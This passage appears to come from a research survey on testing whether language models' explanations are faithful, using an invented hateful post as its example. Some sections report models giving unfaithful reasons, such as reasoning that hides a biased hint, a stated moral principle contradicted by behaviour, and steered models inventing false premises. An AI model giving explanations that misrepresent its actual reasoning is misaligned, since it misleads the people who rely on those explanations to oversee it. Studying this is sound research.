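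Replacing words with fluent text can still mislead if the replacements are chosen to change the label. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had language models list the words behind their own sentiment labels. They then blanked out those words and told the same model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment reversed. With three words replaced in product reviews, GPT-4o's label changed at least 93% of the time. But the reviews averaged only 11 words, and the study didn't test randomly chosen words for comparison. By the same method, blanking "street" and "moved in" in the invented post could give "This was a lovely party before the refugee families went home". The label would probably change, even if neither phrase had affected the original label.

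### Majority, union and graded highlights

Annotators often highlight different words in contested posts, so a model's scores may depend on how its developers combine those highlights. Muscato and colleagues tested this with two BERT models, one for the English posts in HateXplain and one for about 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians. They used two training methods. The first, described earlier, trains a single attention head to match human highlights. The second trains the model to predict highlights that have been partly hidden, then trains it on the labels. Both methods use the model's attention weights as its highlights.

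Suppose all three annotators mark "refugee", two mark "families" and one marks "lovely". The majority highlight contains "refugee" and "families", and the union contains all three words. A graded highlight records the share of annotators who chose each word, here 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The table gives ordinary comprehensiveness for each kind of highlight, with a range where the study reports two graded versions.

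| Language and training method | Majority | Union | Graded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, hidden highlights | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.26–0.37 |
| English, attention head | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.33–0.41 |
| Portuguese, hidden highlights | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.19–0.30 |
| Portuguese, attention head | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.14–0.39 |

No kind of highlight wins throughout. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer representations generally do better, but for faithfulness they find this mainly with the soft scores. In the third row, for example, soft comprehensiveness rises from 0.12 with majority highlights to 0.61 with the union. (The models trained on graded highlights also had soft labels, so the study can't separate the two effects.)

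The ordinary and soft versions of comprehensiveness don't seem to measure the same thing. Across roughly ten configurations per language, their correlation was 0.41 in English and 0.01 in Portuguese. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were more strongly correlated, at −0.52 in English and −0.74 in Portuguese. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so these negative correlations mean that configurations that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other, although Muscato and colleagues call this a trade-off.

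Plausibility, measured here as overlap with human highlights, and faithfulness sometimes rank the models differently. With majority highlights in English, the attention-head method had a higher overlap score than the hidden-highlights method (0.54 against 0.14) but lower comprehensiveness (0.42 against 0.48). Sufficiency was better for the attention-head method, so this comparison is mixed. The contrast is clearer within the hidden-highlights method. When it was switched from majority to union highlights, its overlap rose from 0.14 to 0.50, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.48 to 0.42 and sufficiency worsened from 0.07 to 0.10. These differences in faithfulness are small and come from one random seed, but they give no sign that the large gain in plausibility improved faithfulness.

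Mathew and colleagues had similarly found that their BERT model trained on human highlights had the best comprehensiveness in their comparison, 0.50, when they used LIME to choose the words, and the lowest overlap with people's highlights.

The highest overlap score in English, 0.56, came from a model trained on randomly sampled words, which casts some doubt on the measure itself. If the words were sampled from whole posts, the model learned nothing about which words people mark and should have scored poorly.

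### Strong highlights on wrong labels

SHAP values raise a different question, which is whether a strong highlight makes a label more trustworthy. For word i in a text of n words, the SHAP value is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

S stands for each possible set of the other words in turn, |S| is the number of words in it, and f(S) is the classifier's confidence when it receives only those words. Suppose the whole text is "refugee families", and the classifier's confidence is 0.30 for a blank text, 0.70 for "refugee" alone, 0.30 for "families" alone and 0.82 for both. "Refugee" adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.52 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.46. "Families" adds 0 if it comes first and 0.12 if it comes second, so its value is 0.06. The two values add up to 0.52, which is the total rise in confidence from the blank text to the full text.

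Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, compared a standard bias detector with a second one that had extra pre-training for the domain, using BABE, the dataset of news sentences labelled by trained annotators. Ghosh reports false-positive rates of 15.6% for the first and 5.7% for the second, which match the shares of false positives in the samples chosen for SHAP analysis (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 8.4% and 2.7% of the unbiased test sentences. The second detector is still much better on this measure, partly because it flags fewer sentences overall. It found 70% of the biased sentences, compared with 80% for the first, and had a lower macro-F1 (0.823 compared with 0.852).

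In the first detector, the average size of a word's SHAP value was larger on false positives than on correct detections. In the second, it was larger on correct detections. Ghosh takes this to mean that the first detector had stronger evidence for its mistakes than for its correct answers. But the average includes words that pushed away from "biased" as well as words that pushed towards it. "Said" and "tuesday" were among the most influential words in the first detector's false positives, and both pushed away, so some of what Ghosh counts as stronger evidence was evidence against the label.

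Large values on mistakes would not make the explanations unfaithful either. The comparison does support warning editors that a brightly highlighted word is no sign that the detector is right. Ghosh did not use deletion to test whether the SHAP values describe the detectors accurately. Like deletion tests, SHAP hides words, so it has the same oddness problem, which tests that switch off attention heads inside a detector avoid.

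### Written reasons

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, judges deletion scores unsuitable for natural-language explanations. The explanation "It blames refugee families for the street's decline" contains "blames" and "decline", which cannot be deleted from the post because they are not in it. A researcher could delete the words that the explanation shares with the post, such as "refugee families". But that would make both the keyword classifier and the blame classifier less confident, so it would not show which of them the explanation describes.

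Some reasons depend on the absence of certain words, so there is nothing to delete. If a classifier gave annotator C's reason, that the post contains no insult or threat, a researcher would have to add an insult to the post and see whether the label changed.

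## Testing written reasons by changing the text

If adding a word to a post changes the classifier's label, the word affected the label, so an explanation of the new label should mention it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) use this idea as a test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. In a second test, they turn the explanation back into a text and check whether it gets the same label.

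### Inserting a word

The insertion test has three steps:

1. Insert a word or short phrase into the text and run the model again.
2. If the label stays the same, try another insertion.
3. If the label changes, check whether the new explanation mentions any of the inserted words. If it doesn't, count it as unfaithful.

Suppose a researcher edits the invented post to read "This was a lovely street before the kind refugee families moved in", and the label changes from "hateful" to "not hateful". The explanation "It calls the families kind" passes the test, while "It contains no insult or threat" fails, although it sounds just as reasonable.

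Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on versions of T5, a small language model by today's standards. They had trained these versions to label and explain examples from three datasets, one on natural language inference and two on common sense. In one example, the model had to judge whether a description of a musician in a black suit supported the sentence "A tall person in a suit". Adding "blue" before "suit" changed its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color. For the worst-scoring model on each dataset, the researchers found at least one such failure on 37%, 52% and 59% of the test examples.

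These percentages don't estimate how often the explanations were unfaithful. The researchers tried up to 32 insertions per example, half written by a second model and half random adjectives or adverbs, and counted the example as a failure if any one insertion exposed an unfaithful explanation. More attempts would probably have found more failures. A new word can also change the label indirectly, by changing how the model treats the words around it. Atanasova and colleagues accept this, but argue that the explanation should still mention the word, because the label changed when they added it.

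The test also misses the fault in the keyword classifier. The invented post still contains "refugee" whatever the researcher adds, so the label never changes. The test therefore never reaches its third step and doesn't expose the false sentence about blame. To find the fault, the researcher would have to change a word already in the post.

The companion test, input reconstruction, builds a new text from the stated reasons alone and checks whether the model gives it the same label. It should if those reasons were enough to produce the original label. For example, a T5 model labeled a pair of sentences "neutral" and gave the explanation, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". The model classified the second sentence as following from the first, so its explanation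 failed the test. In the inference dataset, 8–10% of all test examples failed, though the researchers could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs. In one of the common-sense datasets, 23–40% failed.

Input reconstruction works poorly for hate speech because an explanation can describe a hateful post without being hateful itself. An example is "It blames refugee families for the street's decline". The blame classifier might well label that sentence "not hateful", so the explanation would fail the test even though it is faithful. The keyword classifier would label it "hateful" because it contains "refugee", and the same explanation would pass despite being false for that classifier.

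### Measuring the size of the shift

Siegel and colleagues identified two faults in the insertion test. First, a model can get a perfect score by copying the whole text into every explanation, since the explanation will then always include the inserted word. Second, the test counts an inserted word only if it changes the label. A word that moves a probability from 49% to 51% counts, but one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

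Their correlational test, published in 2024, measures how far each insertion shifts the model's probabilities:

shift = ½ Σ |P_before(y) − P_after(y)|

The sum runs over all the labels. With two labels, the shift is the change in the probability of either one. The test then correlates the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentions the word (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). A positive correlation means explanations tend to mention the words that caused larger shifts.

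Suppose a classifier gives the original post a 0.90 probability of being "hateful", and a researcher tries four insertions:

| Insertion | P(hateful) afterwards | Shift | Does the label change? | Does the explanation mention the word? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "kind" before "refugee" | 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| "young" before "refugee" | 0.60 | 0.30 | No | No |
| "quiet" before "street" | 0.85 | 0.05 | No | No |
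| "recently" before "moved" | 0.85 | 0.05 | No | Yes |

The insertion test finds nothing wrong. Only "kind" changed the label, and the explanation mentions it. But the average shift is 0.325 for the mentioned words and 0.175 for the others, which gives a correlation of only 0.33. The explanations left out "young", which moved the probability by 30 points, and mentioned "recently", which hardly moved it. If they had mentioned "young" instead of "recently", the correlation would have been 0.88. (It would still be below 1 because a yes-or-no mention can't reflect the difference between 0.60 and 0.30.)

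Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to three sizes of Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, and the results of the two tests differed sharply. Of the three datasets, the explanations did best on the insertion test with a set of common-sense questions, where they omitted the decisive word 24% to 32% of the time, but the correlations there were only 0.04 to 0.08. These explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words mattered. On natural language inference, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, and the largest model had the highest.

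The correlational test still checks only whether a word appears, not what the explanation claims about it. It would also miss the fault in the keyword classifier, because adding adjectives and adverbs would not change that classifier's probabilities.

### Asking the model for the edit

A researcher can instead ask the model what change to the text would have produced the other label, then make that change and run the model again in a new conversation. The edited text is called a self-generated counterfactual. It is valid if the label changes, and minimal if no smaller edit would have changed the label.

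An explanation of this kind needs an edit that is small and changes the label. If the blame classifier proposed "This is a lovely street, and the refugee families are wonderful neighbours," the label would probably change, but so much of the post would be different that a moderator would learn little about what mattered. Replacing "lovely" with "nice" is a small edit, but it keeps the blame and probably the label. Changing "before" to "when" is more informative, because "This was a lovely street when the refugee families moved in" removes the blame by changing one word. If the keyword classifier proposed the same edit, running it on the edited post would expose the mistake, because the label would stay "hateful".

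With ordinary text, nobody can try every possible edit to find the smallest one that changes a model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using short descriptions built from two to four facts. The models had to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each dataset contained every permitted combination of facts, which came to between 1,600 and 1,936 descriptions. The researchers collected a model's answer to all of them, so for any description they could find the most similar one that the model answered differently.

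The study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3. When asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually proposed edits that changed their answer but were much larger than necessary. Every edit from o3 changed its answer, but on average its edits overshot the smallest edit that would have worked by 16%, 42% and 50% of the full width of the three datasets. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

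When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Only about 40% of o3's edits were valid, though these now overshot by only 1–2%. Averaged over all models and datasets, the share of exactly minimal edits rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler causes of the failed edits. Unstable answers weren't the main problem, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, where 91.4% of the failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic wasn't the main problem either, since the reasoning models could compare the sizes of edits almost perfectly. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer to the edited case. Instructing it to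 do so raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues found better results on ordinary text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, all released in 2024, to edit film reviews and natural language inference examples. The table gives the share of edits that changed the model's own label, averaged over three prompting methods.

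| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Inference | Llama 3 | 20% | 89% |
| Inference | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made a higher share of their edits to words that people had highlighted as evidence. For Qwen on film reviews, that share rose from 30% to 59%.

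Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions, but larger models may just be better at the task. Any competent writer can make a negative review positive by replacing "dull" with "engaging", without knowing anything about the classifier. The edits stayed fairly close to the original texts, but the study didn't search for the smallest edit that would have worked, so the edits may still have changed more than necessary. Disputed posts are probably more like the income task, since general knowledge doesn't help much in predicting where a particular model switches from one label to another.

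Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to list the words behind the label first, then change only words from that list. This usually brought the edits closer to the human highlights and the original text. The researchers write that this prompt lowered the share of edits that worked, but in their detailed results that share rose in 11 of 20 settings compared with the plain prompt, and the average rose from 61.8% to 62.9%. The share fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. The large gain in plausibility brought little or no gain in faithfulness.

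### Predicting related cases

A moderator reading an explanation may mainly want to predict how the classifier will label the next post. Simulatability measures how well an explanation helps people make such predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from a text and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the text, the output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered text.

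The counterfactual version can detect the keyword classifier's false explanation about blame, because someone who relied on that explanation would predict the wrong label for the street-party post.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran this test on 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), ranging from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two facts, except in the moral dilemmas, which needed separate treatment. Five other language models predicted a model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, once with its explanation and once without.

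With A as the share of correct predictions, the measure is

normalised gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This cut prediction errors by about a third, a normalised gain of 34.7% (9.55 of a possible 27.5 points). Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It rose with model size in the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the leading commercial models, and the highest gain came from a Gemma 3 model with only 4 billion parameters.

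Some explanations were badly misleading. Mayne and colleagues found that all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 13% for the smallest Gemma model and about 7% for frontier models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

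Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and roughly nine tenths of the gain in prediction remained. Normalised gains were 30–36% with a model's own explanations and 28–33% with the replacements. The advantage of a model's own explanations was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. Mayne and colleagues take this consistent difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Most of the gain may have remained because models that give the same answer often use similar criteria, or because a sensible explanation helps predictors whatever its source.

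Explanations also made the predictors less likely to predict wrongly that the second answer would differ from the first. For one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, these false predictions fell from 35% to 18%. The two strongest predictors, which made this mistake less often without explanations, gained only about 5 points from them, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

Explanations seem to help people predict a model's answers less than they help language models used as judges. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, but confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This small gain in accuracy could easily be chance, and practice may have contributed too, because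 participants saw the explanations in a second round. Language-model judges gained far more on average, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The gains also depended heavily on how the questions were altered. Improvement in a language-model judge is therefore not good evidence that moderators would benefit.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that models' explanations didn't help predict their behaviour in a less structured setting. They collected unexpected behaviour from models responding to real user prompts, such as misreading a piece of code, and measured which edits to the prompt changed it. They then showed five other models the original exchange, with and without the original model's explanation of its behaviour, and asked them to predict the effect of each edit. The explanations didn't improve predictions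 for either of the two models tested, which had 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, before any special training in explaining themselves.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent, not whether the explanations are faithful. The tests compare the model's outputs with one another. They argue that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could produce its label by one internal process and its explanation by another and still be consistent.

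To support the argument, they ran existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results varied widely between tests. For one Llama 2 model on natural language inference, the share of explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% to 65%. GPT-2 scored 0% on some tests and 100% on others because its answers barely changed when the text was edited. This variation is a good reason not to treat any one score as a measure of overall faithfulness. Some tests may still measure part of it, since they are designed to detect different faults.

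Parcalabescu and Frank also propose CC-SHAP, a measure that needs no edited texts. It uses SHAP values to calculate how much each input word contributes to the label and, on average, to the words of the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. It is 1 when the proportions match, 0 when the lists are unrelated and negative when they point in opposite directions.

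Here is how it might work on the invented post with the keyword classifier, using made-up contributions for three words:

| Output | "refugee" | "street" | "before" | Similarity to the label's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The label "hateful" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| "It contains the word 'refugee'." | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| "It blames refugee families for the street's decline." | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

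The false explanation scores lower because writing it draws on words that had little effect on the label. Real scores were much lower than either of these, ranging from −0.11 to 0.18 on natural language inference. Some of that gap may be harmless, since writing a sentence draws on words that the label doesn't need. Parcalabescu and Frank state that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency, although it comes closer to the model's internal workings than comparing outputs does.

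*RFEval* (2026) concedes that written reasoning need not correspond to a model's computation, and instead defines faithful reasoning by two properties that researchers can check. The reasoning must be consistent with the answer, and altering the reasoning must be able to change what follows. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and explicitly not as an account of internal computation. *Position* (2026) also treats faithfulness tests as tests of self-consistency, but argues that self-consistency is worth improving for its own sake, including through training.

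Mayne, Kang and colleagues keep the word "faithful" but use it for explanations that help an observer predict the model's answers on related inputs. Their definition assumes that two models that always give the same outputs use the same process. Jacovi and Goldberg had identified this assumption behind earlier tests, and Parcalabescu and Frank reject it.

The objection is right about what the tests can establish, but its importance depends on who needs the explanation. A moderator deciding an appeal needs to know which similar posts the classifier would flag, and an explanation that predicts this correctly is useful whatever the internal process. A developer worried about a hidden fault that appears only in unusual texts needs more than correct predictions, because two processes that agree on every tested post may disagree on the next one. The tests are also better at finding bad explanations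 than at confirming good ones. For example, the GPT-5.2 answers about swerving are strong evidence against the stated principle, even without an examination of the model's internals.

### How the good and bad results fit together

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* share a first author and both test models on simple descriptions of people and patients. The first paper's conclusion is pessimistic and the second's is optimistic because they use different tests. The first requires a model to write a minimal edit, so the model must find the exact point at which its answer changes, while the second checks whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers, which a roughly correct explanation can do. For example, a model might explain that it predicted heart disease because the patient is 60 and has high blood pressure. That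 helps an observer guess its answer for a healthy 35-year-old, even if the model can't correctly state whether its answer would change at 52 or 57.

The optimistic result is also an average, and about two thirds of the prediction errors remain even for the best models. Explanations can therefore help a user overall even though about one in 14 misleads every predictor.

Results also depend on the task. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their negative result may differ from Mayne, Kang and colleagues' positive one because their own study looked at odd behaviour on open-ended prompts rather than classification from a fixed list of facts. Classifying a post about refugees falls between the two, since the labels are fixed but the wording is open-ended.

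Of the seven datasets in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the moral dilemmas are closest to contested classification, because informed people disagree about the answers. They had the lowest normalised gain, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so predictors did better without its explanations. Mayne and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in difficulty and in other ways, so disagreement about the answers may not be the cause of the low gain. None of the seven datasets covers hate speech or toxicity, but other researchers have designed tests for these.

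## Testing written reasons by editing them and by reading internal states

When a classifier writes its reasons before its label, a researcher can leave the post alone and edit the reasons instead. Suppose a model writes this about the invented post and then outputs "hateful":

> The post says the street was lovely until refugee families arrived. That blames them for making it worse. Blaming a group in this way is hateful.

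*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning can look sufficient for the label and correlate strongly with it even when the label depends only on the post. Editing the reasoning tests whether the label depends on it.

### Editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues introduced the standard edits in 2023, in experiments on Claude models. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four of them: cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. Other studies replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer or have the model rewrite it from scratch.

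| Edit | If the label changes | If the label stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the reasoning short | The label depended on the missing part | The rest was enough, or the model worked out the missing part internally |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model used the mistake, or merely copied it | The model ignored its reasoning, or corrected the mistake |
| Paraphrase | The label depended on the wording | The label depends on the meaning, or not on the reasoning at all |
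| Substitute filler, such as dots | The label needed the content | The content was unnecessary, though the extra processing time may have helped |
| Substitute the opposite argument | Reasoning can override the model's first answer | The model ignored the argument, or had good grounds to reject it |
| Sample the reasoning afresh | The label varies with the reasoning, or is itself partly random | The model ignored its reasoning, or every sample argued the same way |

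Fresh sampling is the easiest of these tests to misread. Suppose 95% of the arguments a model might write about the invented post call it hateful, and the label always follows the argument. A majority vote over five samples would give "hateful" 99.9% of the time, even though the label depends entirely on the reasoning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that resampling a moderation model's reasoning five times changed only 2.5% of its labels on text, and suggests that the reasoning may largely come after the decision. Like Na's figure, this one doesn't rule out that the labels depend on the reasoning, because most of the resampled arguments may favor the same label.

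Cutting the reasoning short gives a more graded measure. *LIFT* (2025) defines the score for sentence i and everything after it as

score = log p(y | x, all the reasoning) − log p(y | x, the reasoning before sentence i)

Suppose the probability of "hateful" is 0.95 after all three sentences, 0.90 after the first two and 0.60 after the first. Removing the last two sentences gives a score of 0.46, while removing only the last gives 0.05, so the second sentence, about blame, accounts for most of the 0.46.

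A low score doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models depended less on the end of their reasoning, but could not determine whether the models had memorised the answers or could reconstruct the missing steps internally. Deleting a sentence also leaves the same knowledge in the model's parameters, as Wang, Yu and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). One method they describe therefore trains the model to unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. They also cite a warning about models that favour one answer. For example, a classifier that labels almost everything "not hateful" will keep that label under almost any edit.

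It is also harder to decide what counts as a mistake in contested text than in arithmetic. A wrong sum is a mistake, but the sentence "The post contains no insult or threat" is true of the invented post and supports the opposite label. A researcher who inserts that sentence replaces one reasonable argument with another. If the label changes, the model may have weighed the new argument or simply deferred to it.

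Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, show that different edits to a model's reasoning can give very different impressions of how much its answers depend on that reasoning. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024 on four yes-or-no tasks, one of which asked whether a social interaction was acceptable. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on the task of spotting anachronisms, substituting misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. The models could answer without their reasoning but often followed misleading reasoning when given it.

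The choice of texts also affects measured faithfulness. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses only examples that the model answered correctly, and describes this as standard practice. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured the effect of this filter by changing intermediate values in 1,000 arithmetic problems, rather than in the model's reasoning. GLM-5.3, a reasoning model, changed its answer appropriately on 50.7% of all problems, but on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. With hate speech, the filter would keep texts on which the model agrees with the majority of annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues' classifiers were much less accurate on disputed posts, so the filter would remove many of the posts where faithfulness is hardest to judge.

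### Reasoning models

Also in 2023, Turpin and colleagues edited the prompt instead of the reasoning. They arranged the worked examples so that the right option was always (A), or had the user suggest an answer. Models often switched to the answer these edits favoured, and their reasoning typically didn't mention the pattern or the suggestion.

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, seem to do better on such tests. Wang and colleagues' survey of work up to June 2025 reports that these models were significantly more faithful than others, though still sometimes unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that one comparison behind this finding covered only three reasoning models, one set of multiple-choice questions, and hints that invited the models to agree with the user.

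Written reasons look less faithful when the reasoning itself is edited. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cutting off the end of the reasoning did less damage than inserting errors, especially in models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong final value, models often copied it. Their answers were sensitive to the reasoning, but this is little evidence that they had followed the steps.

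### Probes that predict the label early

If a model has settled on "hateful" before it writes any reasons, its activations at that point may reveal the label. Cox and colleagues tested this with a linear probe. They recorded the activations just before the reasoning began and calculated

w = average activation before a "yes" answer − average activation before a "no" answer

The probe scores a new text by how closely its activation points in the direction w. The researchers measured the probe's success by AUC, the chance that it scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing.

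On social acceptability, the closest of the four tasks to contested classification, the AUC was at least 0.993 for every model. Writing out reasoning changed accuracy there by at most 2.6 percentage points. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, where probes could predict the final answer from the start of the reasoning on easy questions, but much less well on hard ones. Moderation probably resembles the easy questions, because a model can usually form a first impression of a short post without working through any steps.

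Even an accurate early probe doesn't show that the model has already determined the label, because the probe can use anything in the post that happens to predict it. Suppose the blame classifier labels many posts about refugees hateful because they blame refugees for something. A probe that detected only the topic would predict the classifier's labels fairly well, even though the classifier responds to blame.

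A probe may also detect what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time. Another, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Similarly, if a moderation model writes "some readers would call this not hateful", a probe could detect the label "not hateful" even if the model hasn't chosen it.

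The result doesn't hold everywhere. When Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions, probes beat their baselines by 63 points for the final answer and only 23 points for the next option mentioned. The model, task, probe and positions in the text all differed, so Han and colleagues can't tell what reversed the order. Some of their probes also failed to train properly, and they warn that such a failure isn't evidence that the information is absent.

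*Why2Speak* (2026) points out that activations taken after the reasoning may contain information copied from it. A probe that finds "blame" in those activations may only be detecting the word "blames" from the model's own second sentence.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers can push its activations along it. This is called steering:

new activation = old activation + αw

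α sets the strength and sign of the push. Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token the model wrote and compared it with pushes of the same size in random directions perpendicular to w. Pushing along w always changed more answers than the random pushes did. The random pushes still changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if they damaged the model and it started guessing. When they repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, neither kind of push changed many answers.

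Some models invented premises to support the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) saw similar behavior when they steered reasoning models that were choosing whether to use a software tool. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and test, and the models often justified the reversal in their reasoning.

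These experiments show that the direction can influence the answer. They are weaker evidence that the original reasoning had no effect on the answer, because Cox and colleagues steered the model while it was writing, which may have changed the reasoning and, in turn, the answer. The clearest evidence that steering changed the answer directly, rather than through the reasoning, comes from cases where the model wrote true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

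Han and colleagues swapped activations instead. Just before the model named one candidate, they inserted the activation from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. What a model is about to write and what it will eventually answer can therefore come apart. (They ran this experiment after an attempt at steering had failed its own checks, and they treat the result as exploratory.)

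### NeuroFaith

Steering towards "hateful" can't show whether a particular explanation is true. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, test the content of explanations that a model writes after its label. For classification, the method has three steps:

1. A second language model extracts the concepts that the explanation gives as reasons, choosing from a fixed list.
2. For each concept, the researchers take the average activation for texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't. This gives a direction, c. They remove c from the model's activations in increasing amounts and track the probability of the label.
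3. The faithfulness score is the share of the extracted concepts that affected the label.

In symbols, the second step replaces the activation h with h − λc, for values of λ from 0 to 1, and fits the line

p(label) = β₀ + β₁λ

The slope β₁ is the concept's importance, and the researchers set it to zero if it isn't statistically clear. (They count concepts with a positive score. Taken literally, that would count concepts whose removal made the model more confident, so they presumably mean the size of the fall.)

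Suppose the keyword classifier and the blame classifier both output the explanation "It blames refugee families for the street's decline". The extracted concepts are "refugees", "blame" and "decline", and both classifiers give "hateful" a probability of 0.90 before any concept is removed. The table gives made-up probabilities after fully removing each concept.

| Concept removed | Keyword classifier | Blame classifier |
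| --- | --- | --- |
| Refugees | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Blame | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Decline | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Faithfulness score | 1/3 | 3/3 |

The same sentence gets different scores because the classifiers work differently, as it should in a faithfulness test. But the result is reliable only if the "blame" direction represents blame alone. If most of the texts used to find that direction also mention refugees, removing it will also remove some information about refugees. The keyword classifier's probability would then fall, and its false explanation would score better than it should.

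The score also ignores omissions. An explanation that cites one minor concept and leaves out the main one can score 100%.

Bhan and colleagues tried the method on news articles sorted by topic and on legal provisions. The table covers explanations of correct labels.

| Model | News: accuracy | News: faithfulness | Legal: accuracy | Legal: faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 86.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 58.9% |
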